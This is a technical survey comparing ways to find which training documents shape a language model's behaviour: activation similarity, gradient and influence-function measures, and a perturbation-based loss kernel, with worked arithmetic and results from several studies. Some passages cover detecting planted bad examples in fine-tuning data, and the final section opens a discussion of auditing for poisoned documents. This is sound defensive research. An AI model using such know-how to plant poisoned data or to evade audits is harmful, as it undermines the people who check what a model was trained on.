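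The gradient on C is zero, so its dot product with the gradient on any other example is also zero. Correcting for curvature doesn't change this, because any matrix times a zero vector is zero. But the loss on C rises when the weights move, so C still correlates with A. At v = 0.01 the correlation is so weak that it would take several thousand independent draws to distinguish it from zero.

In this model, small perturbations reproduce the gradient cosine wherever it is defined, and large ones approach the square of the activation cosine. Squaring removes the sign, so x and −x count as identical. The smaller the residuals, the smaller the perturbations must be to reproduce the gradient cosine. If the residuals of A and B were 0.1 and −0.1, their loss correlation would change sign at v = 0.02 instead of 2. As a model fits its data better, the same amount of noise therefore gives a result closer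 to the squared activation cosine. If the model fits two examples exactly, their loss correlation equals the squared activation cosine at any v above zero.

The table assumes equal noise in every direction. The loss kernel instead samples weights with low training loss more often, which changes c to x · Σx′. With the summed loss over A, B and C, β = 1 and no localisation, the correlation between A and B is −0.6, and the correlation between A and C is zero. The model's two weights can set its predictions for the two different inputs independently, so keeping the training loss low doesn't correlate A with C. With this noise, the correlation approaches the squared cosine of the whitened activations as the perturbations grow.

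These results are proved only for a linear model with squared loss, and one of them changes in the last layer of a language model. In the linear model, C disappears from gradient measures first because its curvature stays the same however well the model fits it. With softmax, the curvature also shrinks as the fit improves. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1 − q and a single rival q, the gradient and curvature parts of the loss variance are both proportional to q² when q is small. A well-predicted token's contributions to raw covariances and gradient dot products therefore shrink at the same rate. Cosines and correlations divide out this shrinkage, so they can still detect a relation between two such tokens.

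### Activations and perturbations in general

In one sense, activation similarity is a perturbation-based measure. If we add independent noise with variance v to each weight of one linear layer, the shifts in any one output for two tokens have covariance exactly v(a · a′), where a and a′ are the layer's inputs for those tokens. This is true for noise of any size. Activation similarity therefore measures whether the layer's outputs for two tokens move together. The loss kernel measures whether their losses move together, which also depends on the later layers and the targets.

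Adam and colleagues left open how activation similarity relates to the loss kernel in general, but later work provides partial links. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026), a study of how weight changes relate to activation changes, uses a first-order formula in which a small weight change shifts an activation by the activation's rate of change with respect to the weights, multiplied by the weight change. Under random noise across a whole network, two documents' activations therefore move together when these rates are similar. The rates can differ even when the activations are identical.

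*On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026), which is about noise in training rather than grouping data, works in the opposite direction. Take two inputs whose activations at a layer with weights W are a and a + δ. The smallest change to W that makes the layer respond to a as it now responds to a + δ is

(Wδ)aᵀ / |a|²

If the later layers and the target are the same, the changed model has the same loss on one input as the original model had on the other. Similar activations therefore correspond to a short distance in weight space, but only differences that change the layer's output add to that distance. With the weights (2, 1), the inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both give an output of 2, so the required change is zero although their activation cosine is 0.6. The formula gives the length of one step in weight space for each pair of inputs.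 The loss kernel averages over many random steps, most of them in other directions, so the formula doesn't determine whether the two losses rise and fall together.

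## How far do the measures agree on real models?

Real networks rarely meet the conditions under which the three kinds of measure must agree, so researchers have to test agreement directly. On language models, activation and gradient measures usually rank the same documents quite differently. Measures of the same kind tend to agree better, but how much better depends on the agreement metric.

### Ways to compare two rankings

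Suppose that two measures rank five training documents by their similarity to the Canberra document, with these invented results:

| Training document | Rank by activations | Rank by gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 1 | 5 |
| Australia's parliament | 2 | 1 |
| Canberra's lake | 3 | 2 |
| Capital of France | 4 | 3 |
| Growing beans | 5 | 4 |

Four of the five documents are in the same order in both columns. The exception is the Sydney document, which has similar activations to the query but an opposing gradient.

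Spearman's rank correlation, which the linear datamodeling score also uses, is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks. The squared differences in rank add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 20)/(5 × 24), or 0. Kendall's tau is based on the order of each pair of documents. Six of the ten pairs have the same order in both rankings, and the four that include the Sydney document have opposite orders, so tau is (6 − 4)/10, or 0.2.

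A third option is top-k overlap, the share of the top k documents that two rankings have in common. The top threes here share two documents, which gives 0.67. This is only slightly above the 0.6 that two unrelated rankings of five documents would score on average. For the top 100 of 100,000 documents, the chance level is only 0.001.

Top-k overlap suits long rankings better than Spearman's correlation, which penalises a move from rank 90,000 to 95,000 far more than a move from 1 to 100, although only the second matters to someone reading the top results. Rank-biased overlap combines the overlaps at every depth into one number and gives the top of the list the most weight.

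Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two measures arrange a whole set of documents, so unlike the metrics above, it doesn't need a query. For each measure, one subtracts the average vector from each document's vector and computes the dot product of every pair of documents. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two resulting tables, each treated as a single list of numbers.

A small example has four documents, one in English and one in French about Canberra, and one in each language about beans. If one measure represents only the topic, as 1 or −1, and another represents only the language, their CKA is 0. A measure that represents both equally has a CKA of 0.71 with each of them. Multiplying all of a measure's vectors by −1 doesn't change its CKA with any other measure, because the minus signs cancel in every dot product.

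### An early comparison on BERT

Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, compared activation and gradient measures on BERT. They fine-tuned it for two tasks, labeling the sentiment of a sentence as positive or negative and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each task, they used each measure to rank 500 training examples against each of 100 test examples, then averaged the Spearman correlation between the measures' rankings over the test examples.

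Correcting for curvature hardly changed how gradient-based measures ranked examples. The influence function ranked them much like the gradient dot product, and a normalised influence function ranked them much like gradient cosine. Activation-based and gradient-based measures correlated only modestly.

Labels may explain much of that gap on the sentiment task. With two labels, the last-layer gradient cosine is roughly the activation cosine, with its sign reversed when the two examples have different labels. The last layer also seems to determine most of the gradient results, since influence functions computed on that layer alone ranked examples in almost the same order as those computed on the top five layers.

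Pezeshkpour and colleagues then tested whether the difference in rankings mattered. For each of 50 test examples, they removed the 50 or 500 training examples that a measure ranked highest, retrained the model, and recorded how far the probability of the original prediction fell. The training sets had 6,920 examples for sentiment and 10,000 for sentence pairs.

| Measure used to choose the examples | Sentiment, 50 removed | Sentiment, 500 removed | Sentence pairs, 50 removed | Sentence pairs, 500 removed |
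|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation cosine | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 |
| Activation dot product | 0.059 | 0.513 | 0.106 | 0.273 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.082 | 0.528 | 0.030 | 0.279 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.022 | 0.446 |
| Influence function | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
| Random choice | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |

Removing 500 examples had a large effect whichever measure was used to choose them. On sentence pairs, the activation measures did best with 50 removals, while the gradient dot product and the influence function did best with 500. The smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence of real differences, because there were only 50 test examples and the standard deviation between random choices was about 0.02.

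The results suggest that quite different sets of examples can support the same prediction. If a few thousand training examples teach the model that "delightful" is positive, removing any 500 of the most relevant ones could weaken the prediction. Two measures can therefore do equally well on a removal test without agreeing on which examples matter.

In two other tests, the choice between cosine and dot product mattered more than the choice between activations and gradients. When the query was itself a training example, activation cosine always ranked that example first, and gradient cosine did so more than 92% of the time. Each dot product ranked it first less than 2% of the time. The gradient dot product did poorly because a few training examples with very long gradients ranked highest for every query.

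The other test used sentence pairs that the model got wrong because the two sentences shared many words. A good measure should find the training examples that taught the model this shortcut. The average word overlap in the top-ranked training example was 0.56 for activation cosine and 0.55 for gradient cosine, but only 0.44 and 0.43 for the two dot products, compared with 0.40 for a random choice.

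### Twelve methods on newer models

Schoenegger and Roth carried out a much broader comparison. They tested 12 methods from four families:

| Family | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Raw gradients, gradients scaled to length 1, Adam-adjusted gradients, Hessian-adjusted gradients |
| Internal states | RepSim, mean pooling, attention patterns |
| Embedding models | Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B |
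| Word overlap | BM25, TF-IDF, Jaccard similarity |

BM25, a formula from search engines, scores a document higher if it contains the query's words, especially rare ones, and adjusts for the document's length. TF-IDF also gives rare words more weight. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either.

The study compared the methods on 35 models, made by fine-tuning each of seven base models separately on five datasets. The base models came from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama series and had 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The datasets covered general instructions, maths, code, reading comprehension and a benchmark for tracing facts. Each comparison used 1,000 random documents from the dataset the model was fine-tuned on.

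The gradient methods formed one tight group under CKA, and the two embedding models formed another. Rank correlations were weaker, and only the two embedding models formed a clear group. These correlations were moderate at best within families, low across families, and negligible between gradient methods and embedding models.

The internal-state methods did not closely resemble one another. Attention patterns were relatively close to BM25 by CKA, even though the two gave different rankings for individual queries. Document length could partly explain this closeness, since a longer document has more non-zero attention values and more words to match. Schoenegger and Roth did not test this explanation.

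They also looked at the five nearest neighbours of individual documents in fine-tuned Olmo 3 models. For each pair of methods and each dataset, they picked out the document on which the two methods agreed most. These are the numbers of neighbours, out of five, that the methods shared in those best cases:

| Dataset | Raw gradients and RepSim | Raw gradients and embedding model | Raw gradients and BM25 | RepSim and BM25 |
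|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact tracing | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Maths | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Code | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Reading comprehension | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| General instructions | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

On maths and reading comprehension, raw gradients and RepSim never shared more than two neighbours out of five. The overlaps between raw gradients and BM25 are close to chance. If two methods ranked 1,000 documents independently, their top fives would share a neighbour for about one document in 40, so the highest overlap among a few hundred documents would almost certainly be at least one. An overlap of four is far beyond chance, so gradients and activations agree on some documents, such as refusals with nearly identical wording.

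These patterns were similar across the 35 models. The choice of dataset accounted for at most about 1.4% of the variance in any of the agreement scores, and the choice of model for about 1%. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes agreement between families as task-dependent.

The gradient results have two limitations. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned with LoRA and added trainable matrices only to the attention layers, so their gradients don't cover the multilayer perceptron layers. For the Hessian-adjusted method, they used a formula that saves compute by inverting the curvature for each example separately and averaging the results, whereas an influence function requires the inverse of the average curvature. A comparison that used EK-FAC on all the weights might give different results.

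### Do the methods agree about pairs?

Earlier studies had found that methods from different families perform about equally well on practical tasks, although their rankings hardly correlate. Schoenegger and Roth suggest an explanation: the methods may disagree about the full ranking but agree about which of two documents matters more. To measure this, they propose a score called cross-method predictability. For one query and two methods, it works as follows:

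1. Draw 2,000 random pairs of documents.
2. For each pair, compute the difference between the two documents' scores under the first method.
3. On 1,600 of the pairs, train a logistic regression to predict from this difference which document the second method ranks higher.
4. Measure the accuracy on the other 400 pairs, where guessing would give 0.5.

Only pairs of methods from the same family consistently predicted each other with an accuracy above 0.75. Across families, the only pairs above 0.65 combined a word-overlap method with an embedding model, so gradients and activations predicted each other with an accuracy of at most 0.65. Even within a family, Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted gradients scored only 0.56 on general instructions, 0.11 to 0.20 lower than on the other datasets.

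The trouble with the proposed explanation is that Kendall's tau already measures agreement about pairs. The logistic regression has one input and no intercept, so all it can learn is whether to keep the first method's order or reverse it. (Schoenegger and Roth also centre the score differences, which should make little difference for random pairs.) If a share c of the pairs are in the same order under both methods, tau is 2c − 1, and the regression's accuracy is c or 1 − c, whichever is larger. Apart from ties and sampling error, this means

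accuracy = (1 + |tau|) / 2

An accuracy of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a tau of 0.5 or −0.5, and an accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to a tau of 0.3 or −0.3. Unlike an average of tau over many queries, predictability doesn't depend on the sign of tau.

Suppose two methods rank documents in the same order for one query and in reverse order for another. Tau is 1 for the first query and −1 for the second, so the average is 0. Predictability is 100% for both queries.

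Something like this may explain why Schoenegger and Roth found high CKA and high predictability between gradient similarity and the Hessian-adjusted method, but a negligible average rank correlation. The formula implies that the two orderings are strongly related on a typical query, and that the relation is positive about as often as negative. The sign could change from query to query, or between models or datasets. This is an inference, because the paper does not report the signs for individual queries.

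An uncorrected difference in sign convention is a simpler possible explanation, but it would make the average correlation strongly negative, which is hard to reconcile with the word "negligible". The paper's formula for the Hessian-adjusted score starts with a minus sign, so a document that lowers the query's loss gets a negative score but a positive gradient dot product. Without a correction, the two rankings would run in opposite directions on every query, and neither CKA nor predictability would reveal the reversal.

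Whatever the cause, high predictability doesn't make a low-compute method a good substitute for a high-compute one. The regression learns whether to reverse the order from 1,600 of the high-compute method's comparisons for the same query, and someone who uses the low-compute method to avoid running the other won't have those comparisons. Random pairs also provide little information about the top of a ranking, because both documents are in the top tenth in only about 1% of pairs.

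Agreement about pairs was also low across families, so it can't easily explain why different families do equally well on practical tasks either. Schoenegger and Roth present this explanation as a hypothesis for future work. The removal tests on BERT fit the alternative explanation that many different selections of documents are good enough for the task.

### Can a cheap measure filter for an expensive one?

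Influence functions take so much computation that people often use a faster measure to pick candidate documents first. This works only if the faster measure keeps most of the documents that influence functions would rank highly. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, measured how often it does.

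The "data-similarity" in their title is BM25, so their study compares influence with shared words, not activations. They had a language model write 100 sentence openings, such as "To open the locked door, you'll need", and had six models with up to 1.7 billion weights complete them. For each completed text, they ranked 100,000 web documents by BM25 and by influence, computed with EK-FAC. They used the absolute value of the influence, so documents that would raise the loss could rank as highly as documents that would lower it. For OLMo2-1B, one text took about an hour on 16 V100 GPUs.

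Each row of the table shows, for that model, how many of one method's top 100 documents appear in the other method's ranking down to a given depth.

| Depth in the other ranking | BM25's top 100 found in the influence ranking | Influence's top 100 found in the BM25 ranking | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 34% | 28% | 1% |
| 20,000 | About 80% | About 65% | 20% |

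The overlap is far above chance, but most of the top documents differ. Documents with many shared words tend to rank fairly high by influence, while influential documents more often rank low by shared words. The other models showed the same asymmetry near the top of the rankings, although for Gemma3-1B it disappeared beyond a depth of about 5,000.

Agreement between BM25 and influence depended heavily on the query. For "Renewable energy sources include", their top three documents matched closely. For "If you look closely, you will notice", their top documents had nothing obvious in common, perhaps because the opening has no distinctive words. For the locked-door query, the document that BM25 ranked third was about Scrum, a way of organising software projects, and it ranked 9,772nd by influence.

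Using BM25 to cut the collection from 100,000 documents to 1,000 before computing influence would lose about 72 of the 100 most influential documents. Even a filter that kept 20,000 documents would lose about 35 of them.

Anders and colleagues are more optimistic. They recommend searching with BM25 first, then refining the results with influence. When they mixed BM25's top 100 documents for each query with 100 random ones, influence scores separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. When they took the top 100 by influence instead, BM25 scores separated them from random documents with an AUC of only 0.63.

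The first figure shows that most of the documents BM25 finds are also relatively influential. The second figure matters more for a filter, because it indicates how many influential documents BM25 would discard. This asymmetry is a reason against using BM25 as a filter when the aim is to find every influential document, but it matters less when the aim is to find a few good examples quickly.

On OLMo2-1B, Anders and colleagues also tried influence estimates that take less compute. With the plain gradient dot product, 1% of the top 100 documents were also in BM25's top 100, compared with 11% for EK-FAC. They read this as a sign that better influence estimates track shared words more closely. Hubs with long gradients may partly explain the difference, since EK-FAC's curvature correction reduces their advantage. The result fits the best-case neighbour counts in Olmo 3, where raw gradients and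 BM25 shared almost no neighbours.

Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing a filter from the same family as the final measure. For influence functions, that would mean filtering with a gradient method that needs less compute. The advice is sensible given the low agreement across families, but possible sign reversals make it risky. If the filter reverses the order for some queries, keeping only the documents it scores highest would discard those that the final measure ranks first. Keeping both the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring documents would guard against this, but would make the list of candidates longer.

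### Comparisons with perturbation-based measures

None of these three studies includes a perturbation-based measure. Adam and colleagues checked the loss kernel against task labels and WordNet categories, but no published study seems to rank the same documents by the loss kernel, gradients and activations. The nearest evidence for activations comes from Gordon and colleagues, who compared groups of tokens rather than rankings of documents and found that about half of their susceptibility clusters matched a sparse autoencoder feature.

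The closest evidence on gradient-based measures is a set of examples from Kreer and colleagues, who compared the local Bayesian influence function (BIF) with EK-FAC on the image classifier Inception-v1. The BIF is the loss kernel with its sign reversed. For each of four query images, they listed the training images that scored highest and lowest under each method.

In three of the four cases, both methods ranked the same training image as the most influential. The top images mostly looked like the query and had the same label. Others came from related classes, such as oranges and apples for a lemon, or a camera for a rotary phone.

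Four examples are too few to establish how often the methods agree, and Kreer and colleagues don't report a rank correlation or an average overlap. The top result may also be the easiest one to agree on, since almost any measure should give a high score to a training image that closely resembles the query and has the same label.

Further down the lists, the two methods sometimes gave opposite signs. For example, the BIF predicted that training on oranges would lower the loss on the lemon, while EK-FAC predicted that it would raise it. The BIF's scores at the opposing end of the list were typically about a tenth of the size of those at the top, while EK-FAC's were often similar in size at both ends.

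Kreer and colleagues suspect that both signs are right, at different levels of detail. Training on oranges may help the model recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. If the BIF's perturbations are fairly large, they would mostly affect the broad category, so the losses on lemons and oranges would rise and fall together. The same change of sign occurs in the linear model with squared loss as the perturbations grow.

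Damping could also explain the difference. The BIF's settings for these images are equivalent to a damping constant of 100 when the training loss is an average over examples. The paper doesn't give the constant for EK-FAC on these images, but it was 10⁻⁸ in the retraining tests on CIFAR-10. A change in damping alone can reverse the sign of an influence score. Running both methods over a range of matched settings would show whether the disagreement comes from damping or from the higher-order effects that only the BIF can detect.

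The BIF and EK-FAC have similar retraining scores on CIFAR-10, but this doesn't show how closely they agree with each other. Two sets of predictions that each have a correlation of 0.2 with the truth can have any correlation with each other from −0.92 to 1.

The top results looked less alike on language. When Kreer and colleagues searched for passages that influenced an AI assistant's statement of its goals, the two methods' top three passages differed. Some of this difference may be noise. Repeating the EK-FAC calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results, probably because it estimates curvature from randomly sampled model outputs. A method whose ranking changes between runs can't agree perfectly with another method, so a fair comparison would also report how closely two runs of the same method agree.

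## What misleads each measure?

A measure can give the same ranking every time and still group documents by something its user doesn't care about, such as the format of an answer or the length of a text. These errors are hard to notice in ordinary data, where format and subject are correlated. For example, many tests of factual knowledge are multiple-choice, so a measure that grouped documents only by format would seem to group them by knowledge too.

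### Format and content in gradients

To separate the two, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, put the same questions into several formats. The questions came from five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, reading comprehension, grade-school maths, science and predicting the output of code. The seven answer formats fall into three classes:

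| Class | Formats |
|---|---|
| Judging a statement | True/False, Yes/No |
| Choosing from four options | A–D, 1–4, W–Z, a–d |
| Structured output | JSON, a notation for data |

This gives 35 datasets, and any two can share a task, a format, or neither. Kim and colleagues took 64 examples from each dataset and computed the gradient of the loss on the answer alone. They left out the model's first and last weight matrices, which convert tokens to vectors and vectors to token scores, to keep shared answer tokens from driving the results. For each pair of datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity between gradients over all 64 × 64 pairs of examples.

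These averages need a correction because the gradients of single examples are noisy. Suppose that every gradient in dataset A is a shared direction plus independent noise, and let c(A) be the average cosine between two different examples in A. Noise then shrinks the average cosine between datasets A and B by a factor of √(c(A) c(B)), so

corrected alignment = average cosine between A and B / √(c(A) c(B))

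If the averages within the two datasets are 0.25 and 0.16, and the average between them is 0.08, the corrected alignment is 0.08/0.2, or 0.4. Without the correction, two datasets with noisy gradients would look almost unrelated even if their shared directions were the same. As a baseline, Kim and colleagues used the 280 pairs of datasets that shared neither a task nor a class of formats. These pairs had an average alignment of −0.001, and none exceeded 0.03.

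Alignment was about 0.4 between datasets with the same class of formats but different tasks, and about 0 between datasets with the same task but different classes of formats. A maths benchmark with lettered options therefore resembled a science benchmark with lettered options far more than it resembled its own True/False version. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in eight models with 1 to 13 billion weights. It was present at the earliest pretraining checkpoints and remained after fine-tuning. Shared answer tokens can't fully explain it, since the same-class comparisons include pairs such as A–D and 1–4, which share no answer tokens.

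They then looked for the same bias in the 13,533 examples that *LESS* selected for each of three target benchmarks, from a pool of 270,679. In each case, the target's own format was over-represented:

| Target benchmark | Its answer format | Share of the selection, relative to the pool |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | Multiple choice | 3.7 times |
| BBH, hard reasoning problems | Step-by-step reasoning | 2.4 times |
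| TydiQA, questions in many languages | Short answers | 1.9 times |

Kim and colleagues labelled the formats with a set of rules, and the labels matched their own judgement on 27 of 30 examples. A broader definition of step-by-step reasoning lowers the figure for BBH to 1.7.

The 3.7-fold increase for MMLU is a small change in the selection as a whole, because multiple-choice answers make up only 0.9% of the pool and would still be only about 3% of the selection. Long answers changed more, falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the selection for MMLU. LESS mostly replaced long answers with short ones, few of which were multiple-choice.

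### What the format experiment refutes

According to LESS, selecting data by gradients goes "beyond surface form cues" and finds examples that demonstrate the reasoning skills a task needs. But the English example that LESS retrieved for a Bengali query shared both the query's task and its format, so either could explain why it was selected.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that similar gradients are poor evidence of a shared skill when the format could explain the similarity. Kim and colleagues dispute the usual explanation for the gains from gradient-based selection, but not that the gains exist. They acknowledge that training data in the right format often improves benchmark scores. For example, a model that has to answer with a letter may benefit from practice at answering with letters.

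The experiment also does not show that gradients ignore content. A dataset's corrected alignment with itself is 1 by definition, so differences in content could explain much of the drop to 0.4 between different tasks in the same format. Averages over whole datasets can also hide links between individual examples. If two versions of a benchmark use the same 64 questions, only 64 of the 4,096 pairs match a question with itself. Even if those pairs all had a cosine of 0.5 and the rest 0, the average before correction would be only about 0.008.

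The differences described here as "format" may also be differences in skill. Judging a statement, choosing from four options and writing out an answer are different tasks, and a model might use different weights for each. If so, the gradients LESS uses would reflect a skill, though not the one the benchmark is meant to test. The experiment can't rule this out, but either way LESS would mislead someone looking for data that teaches maths.

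The result may not carry over to pretraining documents. When the answer is one letter, the loss depends almost entirely on a token that the format dictates. In pretraining, the loss covers every token, including the words that convey the subject. Grosse and colleagues found that the links between influential pretraining documents and a model's output become more abstract as models get larger. Kim and colleagues treat that as a separate question from their own.

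### Length and gradient size

Averaging the loss over tokens tends to give longer documents smaller gradients. If the gradients for n tokens were independent random vectors of equal length, their average would be shorter by a factor of about √n, so a 100-token answer would have a gradient about a tenth as long as a one-token answer's. Real token gradients aren't independent, but the effect is strong in the datasets used for LESS, and adjusting the gradients for the Adam optimiser doesn't remove it.

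With the dot product, short documents tend to get more extreme scores in both directions. In the LESS experiments, training on data selected with the dot product was sometimes worse than training on random data. Training only on short answers probably also makes a model worse at writing long ones.

Cosine similarity removes the effect of gradient size, but this helps only when size isn't a useful clue. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted bad examples in fine-tuning data and used several gradient methods to find them. These are the areas under the precision-recall curve for Llama 2 7B, where 1 is perfect:

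| Method | Harmful answers | False answers about silver |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, dot product | 0.117 | 0.550 |
| TracIn, normalised | 0.332 | 0.354 |
| LESS, cosine | 0.591 | 0.250 |

Normalising helped find the harmful answers but made it harder to find the false ones, which gave the symbol for silver as Na. One possible reason is that the false answers had unusually large gradients, because they were short or contradicted what the model had already learned. The order of the three methods was the same on the other two models tested. LESS also differs from TracIn in its Adam correction, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of cosine.

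Even with cosine similarity, some tasks get higher scores than others for reasons unrelated to relevance. Averages are higher when a task's gradients point in similar directions, which is why Kim and colleagues needed their correction. One-letter answers may have unusually consistent gradients. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.769 between a target task's answer length and the average influence of the training data on that task. MMLU had the shortest answers and the highest average influence, yet performance on it got worse.

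That correlation is weak evidence, because it covers six tasks and leaves out a seventh that didn't fit. With six points, chance alone would give a correlation at least this strong about 7% of the time. Across individual examples, the correlation was only −0.083. But the scores for different tasks clearly aren't on a common scale, so adding them up to choose data for several tasks at once is risky.

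### Surface markers of confidence

Gradient methods can also respond to stock phrases. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, studied which training data influences a model's statements about how sure it is. They had models answer a question and then give the probability that the answer was correct. For each exchange, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. They then compared the gradient cosines of the two groups, one pair of texts at a time.

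In OLMo2-13B, texts about the subject won 44% of comparisons against texts about confidence (0.78 wins per loss). In the smaller OLMo2-7B, they won 59% (1.42 wins per loss). Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

Their method may itself favour surface markers. It uses gradients only for the layer that converts tokens to vectors, so only tokens that two texts share can contribute to their similarity. Any training text that contains "probability" and "correct", whatever its subject, shares tokens with every exchange.

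The gradient for each exchange covers the question, the answer and the request as well as the stated probability. Leaving out the probability barely changed the ratios, which became 0.75 and 1.41. Xia and colleagues consider this a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the scores depend little on the stated probability. The result also depends on how the scores are summarized. For OLMo2-13B, the texts about the subject had higher scores on average but scored lower in most of the individual comparisons.

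### Do activations and the loss kernel favour format too?

No one seems to have published a test of RepSim or the loss kernel like the one by Kim and colleagues. The closest test for activations is in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026). They wrote prompts for seven relations between words, such as opposites, plurals and past tenses, each in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format through four models with 7 to 72 billion weights and compared the outputs of two sets of attention heads.

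One set contained the heads that most affected the models' answers. In Llama 3.1 70B, the outputs of these heads had an average cosine of 0.90 between prompts with the same type of question, open or multiple-choice. Their outputs were nearly perpendicular between an open question and a multiple-choice question about the same relation. The other set contained heads that Opiełka and colleagues chose because the heads' outputs grouped prompts by relation. Even these outputs had an average cosine of 0.55 between prompts with the same type of question. In all four models, the top ten heads from each set had at most one in common.

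The format also affected what the models wrote. In one experiment, Opiełka and colleagues took the average output of the influential heads on prompts about opposites and added it to the activations of Llama 3.1 70B as it processed the word "salty". The probability of "sweet" rose by 56 percentage points when those prompts were open questions in English, but when they were multiple-choice questions, the probability of an opening bracket rose by 53 points.

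Activations can therefore group texts by format or by content, depending on which part of the model one compares. This doesn't tell us which would dominate in RepSim, because the final hidden state combines the outputs of all the heads and the other layers. (RepSim's better-known weaknesses are that a few directions can dominate the comparison and that it ignores the targets.)

There is even less evidence for the loss kernel. The arithmetic test by Adam and colleagues used separate sets of tokens for addition and division, so it couldn't show whether the loss kernel groups examples by task or by surface form. With small perturbations, the loss kernel gives nearly the same result as gradient cosine, so it probably shares some of gradient cosine's tendency to group examples by format. But researchers have measured that tendency on whole training examples only for gradients, so the lack of such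 tests for the other two families isn't evidence that they are better.

### When the sampler fails

Perturbation-based measures can also be wrong if the sampler explores the weights near the trained model poorly. Langevin sampling takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so it can fail where the gradient grows too fast. Suppose a model has one weight w and a loss of w⁴. With a step size of 0.01 and no noise, each update subtracts 0.02w³. Starting from 9, the weight moves to −5.6, then −2.1, and continues toward zero. Starting from 11, it moves to −15.6, then 61, then about −4,390.

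*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that the standard proofs that these samplers work assume the gradient grows no faster than the distance from the minimum. This is false even for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one weight matrix after another. With N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so the gradient grows too fast once there are two or more layers.

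To test samplers without such a proof, they needed a quantity with a known value. They used the local learning coefficient λ, which describes how fast the low-loss region shrinks as one tightens the limit on the loss. If the limit is ε above the minimum, the region's volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ. A sampler can estimate λ from how far the training loss rises under perturbation:

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss over the draws − loss of the trained model)

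Mathematicians have worked out the exact value for deep linear networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared it with estimates from five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million weights.

The plain Langevin sampler, which the loss kernel is based on, was accurate only at step sizes where many of its runs diverged. RMSProp-SGLD, a variant that scales each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, was accurate over a wider range and failed more visibly when the step size was too large. On a small language model, the plain sampler could give plausible but wrong estimates with no obvious warning. Kreer and colleagues also got better results over a wider range of settings with samplers like RMSProp-SGLD.

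Passing this test doesn't guarantee a good loss kernel, because the test checks the average of one loss, while the kernel needs the covariance of every pair of losses. Those covariances can be wrong even if no run diverges. Suppose two documents' losses are uncorrelated within each run, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. In one run both losses average 1.0, and in another, which has drifted further from the trained model, both average 1.4. Pooling the two runs gives a correlation of 0.8. Adam and colleagues' formula pools runs this way, by subtracting one overall average for each document.

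The same problem arises within a single run if one includes early draws, when the losses are still rising from their values in the trained model. This shared upward trend makes documents look related. Discarding the early draws helps if the losses have levelled off by the time the remaining draws begin.

Successive draws are also similar, so a run contains less information than the same number of independent draws would. With 2,000 independent draws, the highest of 10,000 correlations between unrelated documents would be about 0.09 by chance. If the 2,000 draws contained only as much information as 100 independent ones, the highest correlation would be nearly 0.4.

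### How much do the settings matter?

Kreer and colleagues tested 20 combinations of inverse temperature and localisation strength on the CIFAR-10 image classifier, with and without discarding the first 100 steps of each run. When they discarded those steps, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) of the local Bayesian influence function (BIF) stayed stable as long as the losses levelled off. Some other runs diverged. They didn't discard any steps in their main comparison with EK-FAC on this classifier.

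The LDS did depend on the settings for the language model Pythia-14M. A stable LDS on images is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two settings can predict retraining equally well and still give a document different neighbours.

Adam and colleagues compared the kernels directly, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Under strong localisation, kernels computed with different values of γ had a CKA close to 1, and each kernel needed fewer steps to converge. This is reassuring about sampling noise, but it doesn't show that strong localisation is the right choice. We should expect the kernel to stop changing as γ grows, because it approaches plain gradient similarity.

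Colour matters more when localisation is weaker. At γ = 100, for example, blue images had especially low correlations with orange ones. Someone who reports only one setting could therefore mistake a property of the sampler for a property of the model. Reporting which neighbours stay the same over a range of settings is safer.

Covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so documents with highly variable losses can dominate a ranking by covariance. Suppose the query's loss has a standard deviation of 0.3. A document with a correlation of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a covariance of 0.027 with the query. Another with a correlation of only 0.2 but a standard deviation of 1 has a covariance of 0.06, so it ranks higher. Correlation avoids this problem but gives tiny shared changes in loss as much weight as large ones.

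## Which measure finds poisoned or harmful documents?

The choice of measure depends on whether the auditor has already caught the model giving a harmful answer. If so, they can use that answer as a query and rank the training documents by their similarity to it. An auditor who only suspects tampering has no query, so they have to group the whole collection and decide whether any group looks planted.

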